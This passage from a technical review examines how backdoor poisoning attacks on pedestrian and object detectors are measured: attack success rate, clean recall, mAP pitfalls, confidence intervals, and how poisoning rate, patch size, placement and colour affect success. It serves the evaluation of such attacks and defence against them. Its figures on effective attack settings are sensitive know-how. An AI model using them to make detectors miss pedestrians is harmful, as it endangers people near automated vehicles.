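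Suppose a test photograph shows five pedestrians. Chan and colleagues would put a patch on each of them and run the detector once. Dunnett and colleagues would make five copies, each with a patch on a different person, and run the detector on each copy.

The two tests can give different results when people stand close together. With everyone patched, Ben's patch may lie inside Ana's box, so her box contains two patches instead of one. If this lowers her score further, the all-at-once ASR will be higher than the one-at-a-time ASR. In most plausible attacks only one person wears the patch, so the one-at-a-time test better reflects the real danger.

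One-at-a-time testing can miss some disappearances, however. When Ben, who has no patch, walks close beside Ana, a correct box for him can also pass the IoU threshold for her. A program that only checks whether some "person" box overlaps Ana will then count her as detected even if the detector missed her, which makes the ASR too low. Assigning each predicted box to at most one person, as standard evaluation does, largely avoids this. The ASR also leaves out cases where Ben disappears because Ana is wearing the patch, so an experimenter has to count those separately.

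The definition of ASR also includes the position of the patch. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with the patch always in the top-left corner of the image, then tested a disappearance attack with a patch 50 pixels across. The ASR was 96.66% with the patch in that same corner, but averaged 16.15% over all positions when they moved the patch across the image in 50-pixel steps. Both measurements are correct, but the average better indicates what happens when an attacker can't choose where the patch will appear in the camera's view.

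### People, frames and videos

The calculations so far count each pedestrian once. An experimenter could instead compute the ASR for each image and average over images, which gives crowded scenes no extra weight. Suppose the detector misses all nine patched people in one photograph and finds the only patched person in another. The ASR is then 90% per person and 50% per image.

Video allows more ways to compute the rate. If a patched pedestrian crosses in front of a camera for 20 frames and the detector misses her in 17, the ASR per frame is 85%. Counted as a single attempt, the attack fails if the detector must miss her in every frame, but succeeds if it must miss her in at least one frame or in more than half of them.

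The same per-frame ASR can correspond to very different rates of missing a pedestrian for an entire crossing. With an ASR of 85% and 20 frames per crossing, the detector would miss the pedestrian in every frame in about 4% of crossings (0.85^20) if misses were independent across frames. If it instead missed some pedestrians in every frame and found the others in every frame, the figure would be 85%. Consecutive frames are very similar, so the true rate will usually lie between the two, and measuring it requires counting the videos in which the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame.

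The same resemblance affects the margin of error. For a share p measured on n independent people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the first-found ASR in the example, p is 0.85 and n is 880, so the interval runs from 82.6% to 87.4%. The all-people version has an n of 1,000, and its interval runs from 84.7% to 88.9%.

These intervals are valid only if each pedestrian is an independent observation, but people in the same video share the light, the background, the camera and often the patch itself. The same person may also appear in hundreds of frames. If the detector misses somebody in frame 40, it will very probably miss her in frame 41, so the second frame adds almost no information.

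Statisticians adjust for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per person and r is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated observations to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the 880 detections were really 44 people filmed in 20 frames each, with an r of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 84 independent observations, and the interval widens to between 77% and 93%. Because r is unknown in practice, researchers often resample whole people or whole videos at random many times and see how much the ASR varies. One-at-a-time testing on photographs needs the same kind of adjustment, because the five copies of a five-person image are nearly identical.

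Even a correct interval describes only one trained detector. Another training run on the same poisoned data, with different random starting weights or a different image order, could produce a backdoor that works better or worse. Reducing that uncertainty requires training several detectors rather than testing one on more pedestrians.

### How many people the patch hides by itself

Running a clean-trained detector on the same patched images shows how many people the patch hides by covering part of the body. In the invented example, that detector loses 36 of the 900 people it first found, or 4.0%, with a confidence interval from 2.7% to 5.3% if the detections are independent. The backdoored detector loses 85.0%. About 81 of those 85 percentage points come from the poisoned training, an approximate figure because the two detectors did not first find exactly the same people.

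Restricting the denominator to objects the detector found before they were patched can't replace this control, because a patch over a pedestrian's head might also hide her from a detector without a backdoor. *Attacking by Aligning* claims that this restriction ensures that the backdoor caused each disappearance, but it ensures only that the detector could find the object without the patch.

In the paper's control, clean-trained detectors missed 6.6% of the patched objects with YOLOv3, 2.5% with YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, and 1.6% with DETR, an early transformer detector. The corresponding backdoored detectors missed between 50.7% and 93.5%, so the patch covering the object explains little of the result.

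Chan and colleagues ran their control on people with both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and the ASR was below 5%. When they attacked sheep instead, the ASR was 4.7% for the clean-trained detector and 37.2% for the backdoored one. The patch covering the animal could therefore account for about an eighth of that weaker attack's apparent success.

The control has to use the actual patch. A 4.0% loss measured with a small square doesn't apply to a printed shirt, which covers the whole torso, so the shirt needs its own test on a clean-trained detector. Another control is to run the backdoored detector on the same people wearing a plain patch of the same size. If the detector also misses many of them, the training has made it fragile towards stickers in general, and the attacker's pattern matters less than the ASR suggests.

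### Why mAP on patched images is a poor substitute

Luo and colleagues did not report an attack success rate for their attack with zero-size boxes. They put a patch on every object in the COCO test images and measured mAP. The backdoored Faster R-CNN scored 36.9% on clean images and 10.6% on patched ones. Their clean-trained detector fell only from 37.4% to 35.2%, so the patch alone does not explain the backdoored model's drop. The backdoor severely damaged the detector's output, but we can't tell from mAP how many objects disappeared.

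Dunnett and colleagues re-tested this attack and measured both quantities, alongside their own:

| Attack | Detector | mAP on patched images (%) | ASR@50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-size boxes | Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35 |
| Zero-size boxes | FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65 |
| Zero-size boxes | DINO | 0.19 | 97.88 |
| BadDet+ | Faster R-CNN | 0.07 | 98.46 |
| BadDet+ | FCOS | 0.26 | 96.95 |
| BadDet+ | DINO | 0.86 | 97.59 |

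Faster R-CNN still detected more than half of the patched objects, even though its mAP of 3.75% makes the attack look almost completely successful.

Average precision (AP) also penalises wrong boxes, so it can be low even when a detector finds most of the people. Suppose two hypothetical detectors are each tested on 100 patched pedestrians. The first finds 60 of them but ranks four phantom or duplicate boxes ahead of each correct box. Its precision is 0.2 at every hit, so its AP is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second finds only 12 people but makes no false detections, so its AP is also 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The attack success rate (ASR) over all 100 people is 40% for the first detector and 88% for the second.

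COCO averages AP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so loose boxes lower the score further. If every correct box from the first detector has an IoU of 0.62, each counts as a hit at only three of the ten thresholds. The averaged AP drops to 0.036, while the ASR at an IoU of 0.5 remains 40%. Dunnett and colleagues saw duplicates and phantom boxes in the re-tested attack's output, so something similar probably happened there.

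The Faster R-CNN comparison has two complications. First, the backdoored detector had a clean mAP of only 20.41%, compared with 37.0% for the clean-trained one, so the patch didn't cause some of its low score. FCOS is a clearer example. Its backdoored version had a clean mAP of 37.59%, close to the clean-trained 39.2%, but its ASR was only 28.65% even though its patched mAP was 4.89%. Second, patched mAP is measured on images in which every object has a patch, whereas ASR@50 is measured on images with one patch each. If several patches in an image reinforce each other, that would explain part of the gap between the two metrics.

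AP can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Chan and colleagues reported an ASR of 55.3% for YOLOv3 on Pascal VOC, so the detector found at most about 45% of the patched people at a confidence threshold of 0.5. But AP for "person" on the patched images, scored against the true annotations, was 51.0%. AP can't normally exceed the share of people found, so it must have included boxes with scores below 0.5, which a vehicle using that threshold would ignore.

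### Duplicate boxes and the true detection rate

A misclassification attack counts as successful on an object if the detector outputs a box for it with the attacker's false class, even if the detector also outputs one with the true class. Both boxes can reach the planner because many detectors apply non-maximum suppression to each class separately.

Dunnett and colleagues introduced the true detection rate (TDR) to expose these cases. It is the share of patched objects that the detector still reports under their original class. For BadDet's misclassification attack on COCO, with both measures at an IoU threshold of 0.5, they found:

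| Detector | ASR (%) | TDR (%) | Objects with both labels, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45 | 75.94 | 75.39 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48 | 44.74 | 44.22 |
| DINO | 99.26 | 58.34 | 57.60 |

The last column follows from the other two. On FCOS, 99.45% of objects have the false label and 75.94% have the true one, so at least 99.45 + 75.94 − 100 = 75.39% have both. The attack's success rate is therefore above 99% even though about three quarters of the objects kept their correct label.

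A system that keeps only the highest-scoring label in each place may discard Ana's surviving label and miss her, even though she counts as detected in the TDR.

For disappearance, the TDR is 100% minus the ASR when the ASR covers all patched objects and both use the same thresholds, because each object either keeps its original class or does not. The TDR then adds no information. In the invented example, it is 13.2%, because the backdoored detector still finds 132 people.

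### What a reported ASR must state

- The number of pedestrians tested, any minimum size, and whether the denominator includes people whom the detector misses without the patch. The four counts from the first table are better still, since readers can compute either version from them.
- The confidence threshold and the IoU threshold, and whether a box of the wrong class counts as a disappearance.
- The size and position of the patch, and how many people in each image carry one.
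- Whether the unit is a person, an image, a frame or a video, with the number of different people and scenes and an interval that allows for repeated sightings.
- The ASR of a clean-trained detector on the same patched images.
- For a misclassification attack, the TDR.

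## What is clean recall, and what can it hide?

Clean recall is the share of annotated pedestrians that a detector finds in unaltered photographs, at stated confidence and IoU thresholds. In the test set of 1,000 pedestrians, the backdoored detector finds 880 people when nobody wears a patch, so its clean recall is 88.0%. The clean-trained detector finds 900, or 90.0%. Pedestrian detection researchers more often report the miss rate, FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus the recall, or 12.0% for the backdoored detector and 10.0% for the clean-trained one.

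An attacker needs high clean recall because a buyer's acceptance test, run on photographs without the trigger, measures it or something close to it. If the contract asks for 85%, the backdoored detector passes with 88.0%. Few buyers have a clean-trained detector of the same architecture to show them that this score is two points too low. *Dangerous Cloaking*, a 2022 paper on an attack that used everyday items as triggers, concluded that a user who looks only at the clean score would see nothing abnormal. Its backdoored detectors scored no lower than the clean-trained ones, which the paper attributes to the clean images used in retraining.

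### Recall and false alarms

A detector that marked every possible box as a person would have 100% recall. Recall therefore means little without a count of wrong boxes, which pedestrian researchers usually report as false positives per image (FPPI).

Suppose the 1,000 pedestrians appear in 400 photographs. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the backdoored detector outputs 88 wrong boxes, or 0.22 per image, and the clean-trained one outputs 80, or 0.20 per image. If the supplier lowers the backdoored detector's threshold to 0.35, that detector might find 900 people, as many as the clean-trained one, but also output 240 wrong boxes, or 0.60 per image. A buyer who checked only recall would think the two detectors were equally good.

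*Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At 30 frames a second, that is an average of three false detections a second before any later filtering.

Pedestrian benchmarks avoid choosing one working point by using the log-average miss rate. The evaluator varies the confidence threshold, plots the miss rate against false positives per image, and reads off the miss rate at nine points between 0.01 and 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The result is the geometric mean of the nine values:

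log-average miss rate = exp[ (1/9) × Σ ln(miss rate at point i) ]

For the backdoored detector, the invented curve might look like this:

| False positives per image | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (%) | 30 | 25 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The log-average miss rate is 15.6%, slightly below the ordinary average of 16.9%. Because the log-average is a geometric mean, a rise from 9% to 18% at one point counts as much as a rise from 15% to 30% at another. *Exploring Human Vision Driven Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2015) describes this average as preferable to the miss rate at 0.1 alone because it is generally more stable.

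The average is less useful to a buyer because a vehicle runs at one threshold. At 0.22 false positives per image, this detector misses 12% of people, but most of the nine points in the average describe stricter settings that the vehicle never uses. A backdoored detector could match a clean-trained one on the average and still perform worse at the vehicle's setting.

Some false positives also matter more than others. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) separate "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian, from boxes that are near a real person but have the wrong size or position. They argue that ghost detections disturb an automated vehicle far more. The distinction is useful for backdoored detectors because some attacks leave duplicate boxes on people and others leave ghost detections in empty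 places.

### Who the missing people are

Of the 1,000 pedestrians in this example, 200 are distant and 800 are near. The clean-trained detector finds 140 of the distant people (70%), and the backdoored detector finds 122 (61%). Among the near people, the clean-trained detector finds 760 (95%) and the backdoored one finds 758 (94.75%). The 2-point difference in overall recall hides a 9-point loss among distant people, who account for 18 of the 20 extra misses. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were distant, the same percentage-point losses in each group would lower overall recall by only about 0.4 points.

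Poisoning could plausibly reduce clean recall mainly for distant people. A patch on a small figure may cover too few pixels for the network to detect, in which case training with the deleted boxes lowers the scores of small figures in general.

Detection performance differs greatly between such groups even without an attack. On Caltech, a benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car, the detector in *Too Far to See?* (2017) had a log-average miss rate of 1.88% for near pedestrians and 41.85% for far ones. Far pedestrians outnumber near ones in Caltech, so the overall score mostly reflects them and would hide worse detection of near pedestrians, whom a car will reach first.

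Feifel and colleagues compiled results for ten detectors, published between 2018 and 2022, on the CityPersons benchmark. Researchers usually report results on the "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The detectors' log-average miss rates ranged from 8.7% to 11.0% on this subset and from 32.6% to 53.3% on people less than 65% visible.

The reasonable subset can also leave out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the vehicle, as Feifel and colleagues show in one scene. They propose a foreground group of clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall. In their images, people that tall are closer than about 22 metres, which they estimate is the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h. A buyer could ask for recall in that group as well as overall.

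Small groups give uncertain results, however. If the evaluator treats the two detectors' results on the 200 distant people as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point loss runs from about 0 to 18 points. Comparing the detectors person by person is more precise, because both saw the same photographs. Suppose the counts are:

| Outcome on unpatched photographs | Distant | Near | All |
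|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors find the person | 112 | 738 | 850 |
| Only the clean-trained detector does | 28 | 22 | 50 |
| Only the backdoored detector does | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Neither does | 50 | 20 | 70 |

With b people found only by the clean-trained detector, c found only by the backdoored one and n people in the group, the standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

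For the distant group this is 3.0 points, and the interval narrows to between 3 and 15 points. As with the attack success rate, repeated sightings of the same person would widen the interval.

The person-by-person table also shows losses that don't appear in the difference in recall. The backdoored detector misses 50 people whom the clean-trained one finds, but it finds 30 whom the clean-trained one misses, so recall drops by only 20 people in 1,000. It keeps 850 of the clean-trained detector's 900 detections, or 94.4%. Two clean-trained detectors would also disagree about some people, so an evaluator should train a second one, with different random starting weights, to see how much disagreement is normal.

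### What an average over classes can hide

An average over many classes can hide worse pedestrian detection on clean images, just as it hides disappearances on patched ones. If average precision for "person" drops by 20 points and nothing else changes, mAP falls by 1 point on Pascal VOC and by 0.25 points on COCO. A buyer would probably attribute a drop that small to random variation in training.

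Song, Song and colleagues (2026) call this effect dilution in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. They also describe compensation, in which one class's gain cancels another's loss, so the average doesn't change. They test image classifiers that have been retrained or pruned to remove a backdoor. They compare each class's clean accuracy before and after the repair, counting only the losses.

In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the repair cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. But accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. On German traffic signs, another repair raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points while accuracy on one class fell by 25.19. The largest drop for a single class was 52 points, in a CIFAR-100 classifier whose overall accuracy fell by only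 1.91.

Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. If a repair randomly changed whether 20 of them were classified correctly, a class's accuracy would typically move by four or five points, and the worst of the 100 classes would lose about 11. Chance could therefore explain the worst class's loss of 9.67 points in the case where overall accuracy rose by 5.17, but it can't plausibly explain losses of 25 or 52 points.

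The damage was also hard to predict. In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the class the attacker targeted was never the worst affected. An average that gives every class equal weight can hide the damage too. On the traffic signs, where class sizes differ, this average held steady or rose in 14 of 16 cases, but some classes lost accuracy in all 16.

Song and colleagues compared classes, which is coarser than comparing individual people. A repaired pedestrian detector could keep its average precision for "person" but start missing wheelchair users or children, and even a class-by-class table would not show this.

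### What backdoor papers report instead

Backdoor papers generally use clean mAP to show that a detector still works normally. Dunnett and colleagues average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and Liu and colleagues report it at several thresholds. For their experiments, Wang and colleagues kept only backdoored detectors with a clean mAP above 0.6 and an mAP below 0.05 on images with the trigger, both at an IoU of 0.5. Under that rule, a backdoored detector that scores just above 0.6 on clean images could count as working normally even if its clean-trained counterpart scores 0.8.

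Clean mAP also depends only on how the detector ranks its boxes, so it can't reveal a general fall in scores. In the earlier example with pedestrians A to E, multiplying all six scores by 0.7 leaves the ranking unchanged and average precision at 0.76. But at a confidence threshold of 0.5, only the boxes on A and B remain, and recall falls from 0.60 to 0.40. Poisoning that makes the network less confident about people in general could have a similar effect. *Dangerous Cloaking* also checked each of its 20 classes separately, which addresses dilution but not this problem. The log-average miss rate has the same limitation because it is also calculated across thresholds.

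*Camouflage Backdoor Attack against Pedestrian Detection* (2023) does report a form of recall. It gives COCO-style mean average recall, along with mAP and average precision at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, for four detectors trained on KITTI, a benchmark of driving scenes. On clean images, the backdoored detectors scored about the same as the clean-trained ones. On patched images, mean average recall dropped by at most about 20%.

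Mean average recall differs from recall at a vehicle's score threshold. It averages over ten IoU thresholds, so a person whose box has an IoU of 0.77 counts as found at only six of them. It also normally accepts up to 100 boxes per image, almost regardless of their scores. If the patch lowers a person's score from 0.95 to 0.10, a vehicle that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 will miss her, but mean average recall may not change. The 20% drop could therefore understate how many people disappeared, or overstate it if the patch mainly made the boxes less accurate.

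*Mirage*, the lidar attack, reports "clean precision", but this is mAP over pedestrians, cyclists and cars. For its main detector, the figure fell by 6.1 points to 57.5. That drop could come from a loss of 18.3 points on pedestrians alone or 6.1 points on every class.

*Mirage* calls the drop caused by the poisoning itself negligible, because a control with a random trigger lost 7.7 points under the same training schedule. But that control also contained a trigger, and the baseline was the original detector without the extra training. Separating the effect of the poison from that of the training would require a third detector, given the same extra training on unpoisoned data. *Mirage* also uses TDR to mean "total disruption rate", the share of objects that the detector no longer detects or labels as cars, which is nearly the opposite of the true detection rate.

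### A high success rate without a backdoor

Even a very high attack success rate can mislead when clean recall is not reported. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the study of vehicle sounds, the network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the trigger. The trigger was a small square on the spectrogram, the picture of sound that the network receives. The attacker had relabelled 48 truck recordings, about 26% of those in the training data.

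The exact match is not very surprising with so few trucks. The dataset held about 260, of which about 182 were for training, and 37 out of 39 is 94.87%. If the test set contained 39 trucks, each would account for 2.6 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 83% to 99%. A small effect of the square could go unnoticed in so few recordings. But most of the error clearly came from the labels, since relabelling 48 trucks without adding the square had already produced an error rate of 95.7%.

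Recall exposes the failure, because the network recognised at most about 5% of trucks without the square. Calculating the success rate only on trucks the network classified correctly before the square was added would also expose it, because at most two trucks would remain, too few for a meaningful rate.

Overall accuracy did not reveal the damage, since it was 87.44%, compared with 87.6% for the clean-trained network. The paper argues that destroying accuracy on one class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, about 3% for trucks. The relevant share is the one in the test set, and the limit holds only if the poisoning doesn't affect the other classes.

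Accuracy fell by less than this argument implies. If the clean-trained network had recognised nearly all the trucks, failing to recognise 95% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the drop was 0.16. Either that network was already poor at recognising trucks or the poisoned one improved on other classes. The paper reports only that the clean-trained network labelled almost no trucks as cars, so it may have mislabelled them as something else.

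The paper lists per-class scores as a check that catches label flipping but not backdoors. In this experiment the check would have caught both, because the truck class's score had collapsed even without the trigger. But a backdoor that works as intended would pass the check.

### Reporting the two together

The attack success rate and clean recall should describe the same pedestrians. If an experimenter leaves out people too small for the patch when computing the success rate but includes them in clean recall, the two figures refer to different groups, and a poor score on small figures could look like damage from the attack. Results for both detectors also need the same thresholds. Here are those of the invented test set, with both the confidence threshold and the IoU threshold at 0.5:

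| Measure | Backdoored detector | Clean-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall, all people | 88.0% (880 / 1,000) | 90.0% (900 / 1,000) |
| Clean recall, distant people | 61.0% (122 / 200) | 70.0% (140 / 200) |
| Clean recall, near people | 94.75% (758 / 800) | 95.0% (760 / 800) |
| False positives per image, no patch | 0.22 (88 / 400) | 0.20 (80 / 400) |
| ASR, all people | 86.8% (868 / 1,000) | 13.6% (136 / 1,000) |
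| ASR, people first found without the patch | 85.0% (748 / 880) | 4.0% (36 / 900) |

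## How well does the attack work on test images, and what does success depend on?

In most experiments on backdoored detectors, experimenters use software to paste the patch into photographs from a public benchmark, then count the objects the detector no longer finds. Attack success rates (ASRs) in these tests range from 0% to nearly 100%.

### Hiding people on VOC and COCO

The main results for people still come from BadDet (2022). Chan and colleagues chose "person" as the class to hide, poisoned 20% of the training images and used their half-transparent chessboard patch, which measured 29 × 29 pixels.

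| Dataset | Detector | Clean mAP (%) | Clean AP for "person" (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Faster R-CNN | 76.7 | 76.6 | 67.3 |
| Pascal VOC | YOLOv3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 36.9 | 56.8 | 80.0 |
| COCO | YOLOv3 | 53.9 | 75.3 | 57.4 |

On these figures, the detectors still found as many as 20% to 45% of the patched people. Making Faster R-CNN report a nonexistent person was much easier. With a 9-pixel patch and 10% poisoning, that attack worked for 98.1% of patches on VOC and 95.4% on COCO.

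Faster R-CNN lost more people on COCO than on VOC, although the misclassification attack had done worse on COCO. Chan and colleagues don't explain the difference. COCO has many times more annotated people, so the same 20% poisoning rate gives the network far more poisoned examples. People in COCO photographs also tend to be smaller, so a 29-pixel patch fills more of the box and may be easier for the network to detect. But YOLOv3 lost only two points more on COCO than on VOC, and both explanations predict a larger gap.

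### Pedestrians in driving scenes

VOC and COCO are general photo collections. *Camouflage Backdoor Attack against Pedestrian Detection* (2023) used the pedestrians in KITTI's street scenes and attacked Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS. The attack poisoned 5% of the data. The trigger was a white patch at the centre of the person's box, a tenth of the box's width and height, so it covered 1% of its area. On Ana, whose box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the patch would measure 4 by 10 pixels.

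The study doesn't report an attack success rate. Its main evidence is a drop of at most about 20% in mean average recall, but it doesn't say whether that means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original value. The abstract says the attack makes a detector fail "to detect any pedestrians marked with our trigger patterns". The recall figure doesn't support this, because the detectors still placed boxes on most of the patched pedestrians they had found before, though some of those boxes may have had low scores.

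The study also compares each backdoored detector only with itself, with and without the patch, so part of the drop could come from the patch covering the body. That part is probably small, because Luo and colleagues found that a white patch of the same proportions lowered the mAP of three clean-trained detectors on COCO by 2.2 to 4.3 points.

### The number of poisoned images

Chan and colleagues found that the poisoning rate strongly affected the ASR. They also tried to hide sheep, which are much rarer than people in VOC, and the ASR was only 37.2%. They attribute this to the shortage of sheep, since disappearance needs many examples of the target class. But they also poisoned only 1% of the images for sheep, compared with 20% for people. Of VOC's roughly 16,500 training images, 20% would be about 3,300, and only a few hundred show sheep, too few to match that rate. The result is therefore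 little evidence of whether sheep are harder to hide than people when the number of poisoned examples is the same.

The most detailed figures on poisoning rate come from *Attacking by Aligning*, the 2023 clean-label study. Its attack puts patches in the background of training images, and an object of any class may then disappear when it carries one. For YOLOv3 on COCO, with patches 30 pixels square, the results were:

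| Share of images poisoned | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 43.9 | 92.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 99.5 |

The ASR more than doubled when the share of poisoned training images rose from 1% to 5% (roughly 5,900 of about 118,000), then barely changed until the attacker poisoned every image. Clean mAP stayed between 42.0% and 43.9%, compared with 44.3% for the clean-trained detector. The backdoor also worked on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, where a detector trained on the poisoned COCO images missed 97.5% of the patched objects.

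The study's headline claim, an ASR above 92% with 5% of the training images poisoned, applies only to YOLOv3. On YOLOv8, the ASR was 85.9% with 10% poisoned. Even with every training image poisoned, it was only 77.0% on Faster R-CNN and 50.7% on DETR, an early transformer detector.

More poisoning can also damage clean detection. Luo and colleagues saw this trade-off in their zero-size-box attack, and Dunnett and colleagues saw it again in 2026 when they re-tested that attack on traffic signs. With their own method, BadDet+, the ASR on signs rose steadily as the poisoning rate went from 1% to 30%, and peaked somewhere between 30% and 75%.

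### The size of the patch

Researchers size their patches differently, so the share of a pedestrian's box that a patch covers varies widely. Chan and colleagues' chessboard would cover 21% of Ana's box, the white patch in the KITTI study 1%, and the blue square in BadDet+ 0.4%. Dunnett and colleagues scale their patch to the object and say BadDet does the same, but the BadDet paper gives a single size in pixels for its disappearance attack.

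Chan and colleagues found that larger patches made the detector miss more people, but in *Attacking by Aligning*, patch size made little difference. With every image poisoned, YOLOv3 missed 99.5% of objects with a 30-pixel patch and about 98% with patches of 20 or 10 pixels. However, each of those runs used the same patch size in training and testing.

An attacker in the street can't keep the patch at a fixed size in the image, because a patch that spans 30 pixels at 10 metres spans 15 at 20 metres. Dunnett and colleagues therefore re-tested the clean-label attack on COCO, first with the patch at its training size, then with it scaled to a tenth of each object's shorter side, between 4 and 24 pixels. They also trained a second set of detectors on patches of random sizes.

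| Detector | Trained on one size, ASR with that size (%) | Trained on one size, ASR with scaled patches (%) | Trained on random sizes, ASR with fixed patches (%) | Trained on random sizes, ASR with scaled patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8 | 38.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| FCOS | 56.0 | 33.4 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| DINO | 50.7 | 32.2 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

Scaling the patches lowered the original attack's success rate by 19 to 24 points. Training on patches of random sizes removed this drop, so the scaled patches were large enough for the networks to detect. In the original attack, the networks had learned one patch size and often failed to respond to others.

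Liu and colleagues found that DETR was also sensitive to patch size, in an attack that changes the class of every object in the scene. They trained the model with a 50-pixel patch. The ASR was 87% when the test patch was the same size, around 70% when it was 100 pixels, and below 10% when it was 10 pixels.

The re-test's 61.8% and 38.2% aren't directly comparable with the 92% in the 2023 abstract because they describe different detectors. Dunnett and colleagues didn't include YOLO in their COCO experiments. The closest match is Faster R-CNN with fixed-size patches, at 77.0% in 2023 and 61.8% in the re-test. Even there, the poisoning rates may differ. The 77.0% came from poisoning every image, while Dunnett and colleagues say only that they used each attack's default rate, and the 2023 study has several.

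The two studies also count different objects. The 2023 study tested only objects that the detector had found without the patch, whereas ASR@50 includes those it had already missed. Including them should have raised the re-test's figure, so the attack's effect may have shrunk by more than 15 points. The re-test shows that the clean-label attack is weaker on these three detectors than in the headline result and that it depends on patch size, but it doesn't test the YOLOv3 result.

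### Where the patch sits and what it looks like

Chan and colleagues usually put the patch in the top-left corner of the person's box. When they placed it at random inside the box, in both training and test images, Faster R-CNN's ASR on VOC was almost unchanged, at 67.8%. They concluded that location doesn't influence the attack.

On traffic signs, however, attacks succeeded less often when patches were placed at random. Dunnett and colleagues tested attacks on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a large set of street photographs, with patches at fixed or random places on the sign. BadDet+'s ASR on FCOS fell from 93.8% with fixed placement to 83.7% with random placement. The ASR of an attack that only deleted boxes fell from 59.0% to 27.5% on FCOS, and from 65.1% to 17.3% on YOLOv5. These detectors, like Chan and colleagues', had trained on patches in random positions. But Dunnett and colleagues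 used smaller patches, and their attack had to work on signs of every class.

The effect is much larger when the patch can be anywhere in the image. In DETOUR (2026), Liu and colleagues attacked DETR with a 50-pixel patch in 640 × 640 pixel images. Their default target class was "person", and for the disappearance attack they poisoned 70% of the training images. An ordinary patch that was always in the top-left corner during training had an ASR of 99.6% there, but averaged only 9.7% across the image.

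DETOUR varies the trigger patch during training. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many angles and pasted the pictures into the training images at different sizes and positions. The attack success rate (ASR) for hiding the target class was 99.8% with the patch in the corner, and averaged 99.4% across positions in the image. With a 70-pixel patch, the average was 91.5%. On clean images, the backdoored detector's mAP was 52.0%, compared with 53.8% for the detector trained on clean data.

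These figures are far higher than BadDet's, but in this attack the mug doesn't have to be on the person. The test checks whether a mug somewhere in the picture hides people elsewhere in it, so the result doesn't directly measure the chance of missing someone who wears a patch.

The dataset is also uncertain. The paper says it used COCO, but its clean-trained DETR scored 53.8%, far above the 39.9% that *Attacking by Aligning* reports for DETR on COCO. The example images include labels such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike", which are VOC's names for classes that COCO calls "airplane" and "motorcycle". The results may come from VOC, an easier benchmark with fewer classes.

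The pattern on the patch seems to matter less than its size or position. Chan and colleagues replaced the chessboard with pictures of a Poké Ball, a sun and a watermelon and got nearly the same results. *Attacking by Aligning* recorded ASRs of 99.5% for a noise pattern, 99.4% for a copyright mark and 96.8% for a melon.

Dunnett and colleagues also tried squares of other colours on traffic signs. On FCOS, the ASR was 83.7% with blue and 96.3% with green, so the detector still found 16.3% of the signs with a blue square but only 3.7% of those with a green one. Red, yellow and multi-coloured squares also did better than blue. Dunnett and colleagues call the effect of colour minimal. They don't report repeated training runs for this comparison, so chance could explain some of the difference. If so, a ten-point gap between two attacks elsewhere in the paper could also be due to chance.

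### Whether altered data is enough

BadDet, the clean-label attack and the attack with zero-size boxes all assume that someone else trains the detector on the attacker's altered data. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this approach is unreliable for making objects disappear, and that a dependable backdoor needs control of the training itself. Their attack, BadDet+, uses that control to penalise the detector for recognising patched objects. They compared it with an attack that deletes the boxes of patched objects without changing the training procedure. On COCO, the patch was always at the centre of the box. For the signs, the table gives the average over several fixed patch positions.

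| Images | Detector | Clean-trained mAP (%) | Deleted boxes: clean mAP / ASR@50 (%) | BadDet+: clean mAP / ASR@50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 39.2 | 37.3 / 35.1 | 38.0 / 97.0 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | 37.0 | 36.6 / 39.7 | 36.1 / 98.5 |
| COCO | DINO | 50.4 | 38.0 / 97.4 | 44.4 / 97.6 |
| Traffic signs | FCOS | 58.5 | 55.3 / 59.0 | 56.4 / 93.8 |
| Traffic signs | Faster R-CNN | 55.3 | 50.4 / 4.2 | 54.0 / 94.9 |
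| Traffic signs | DINO | 59.3 | 56.3 / 94.4 | 53.2 / 97.8 |
| Traffic signs | YOLOv5 | 60.9 | 54.9 / 65.1 | 57.2 / 93.0 |

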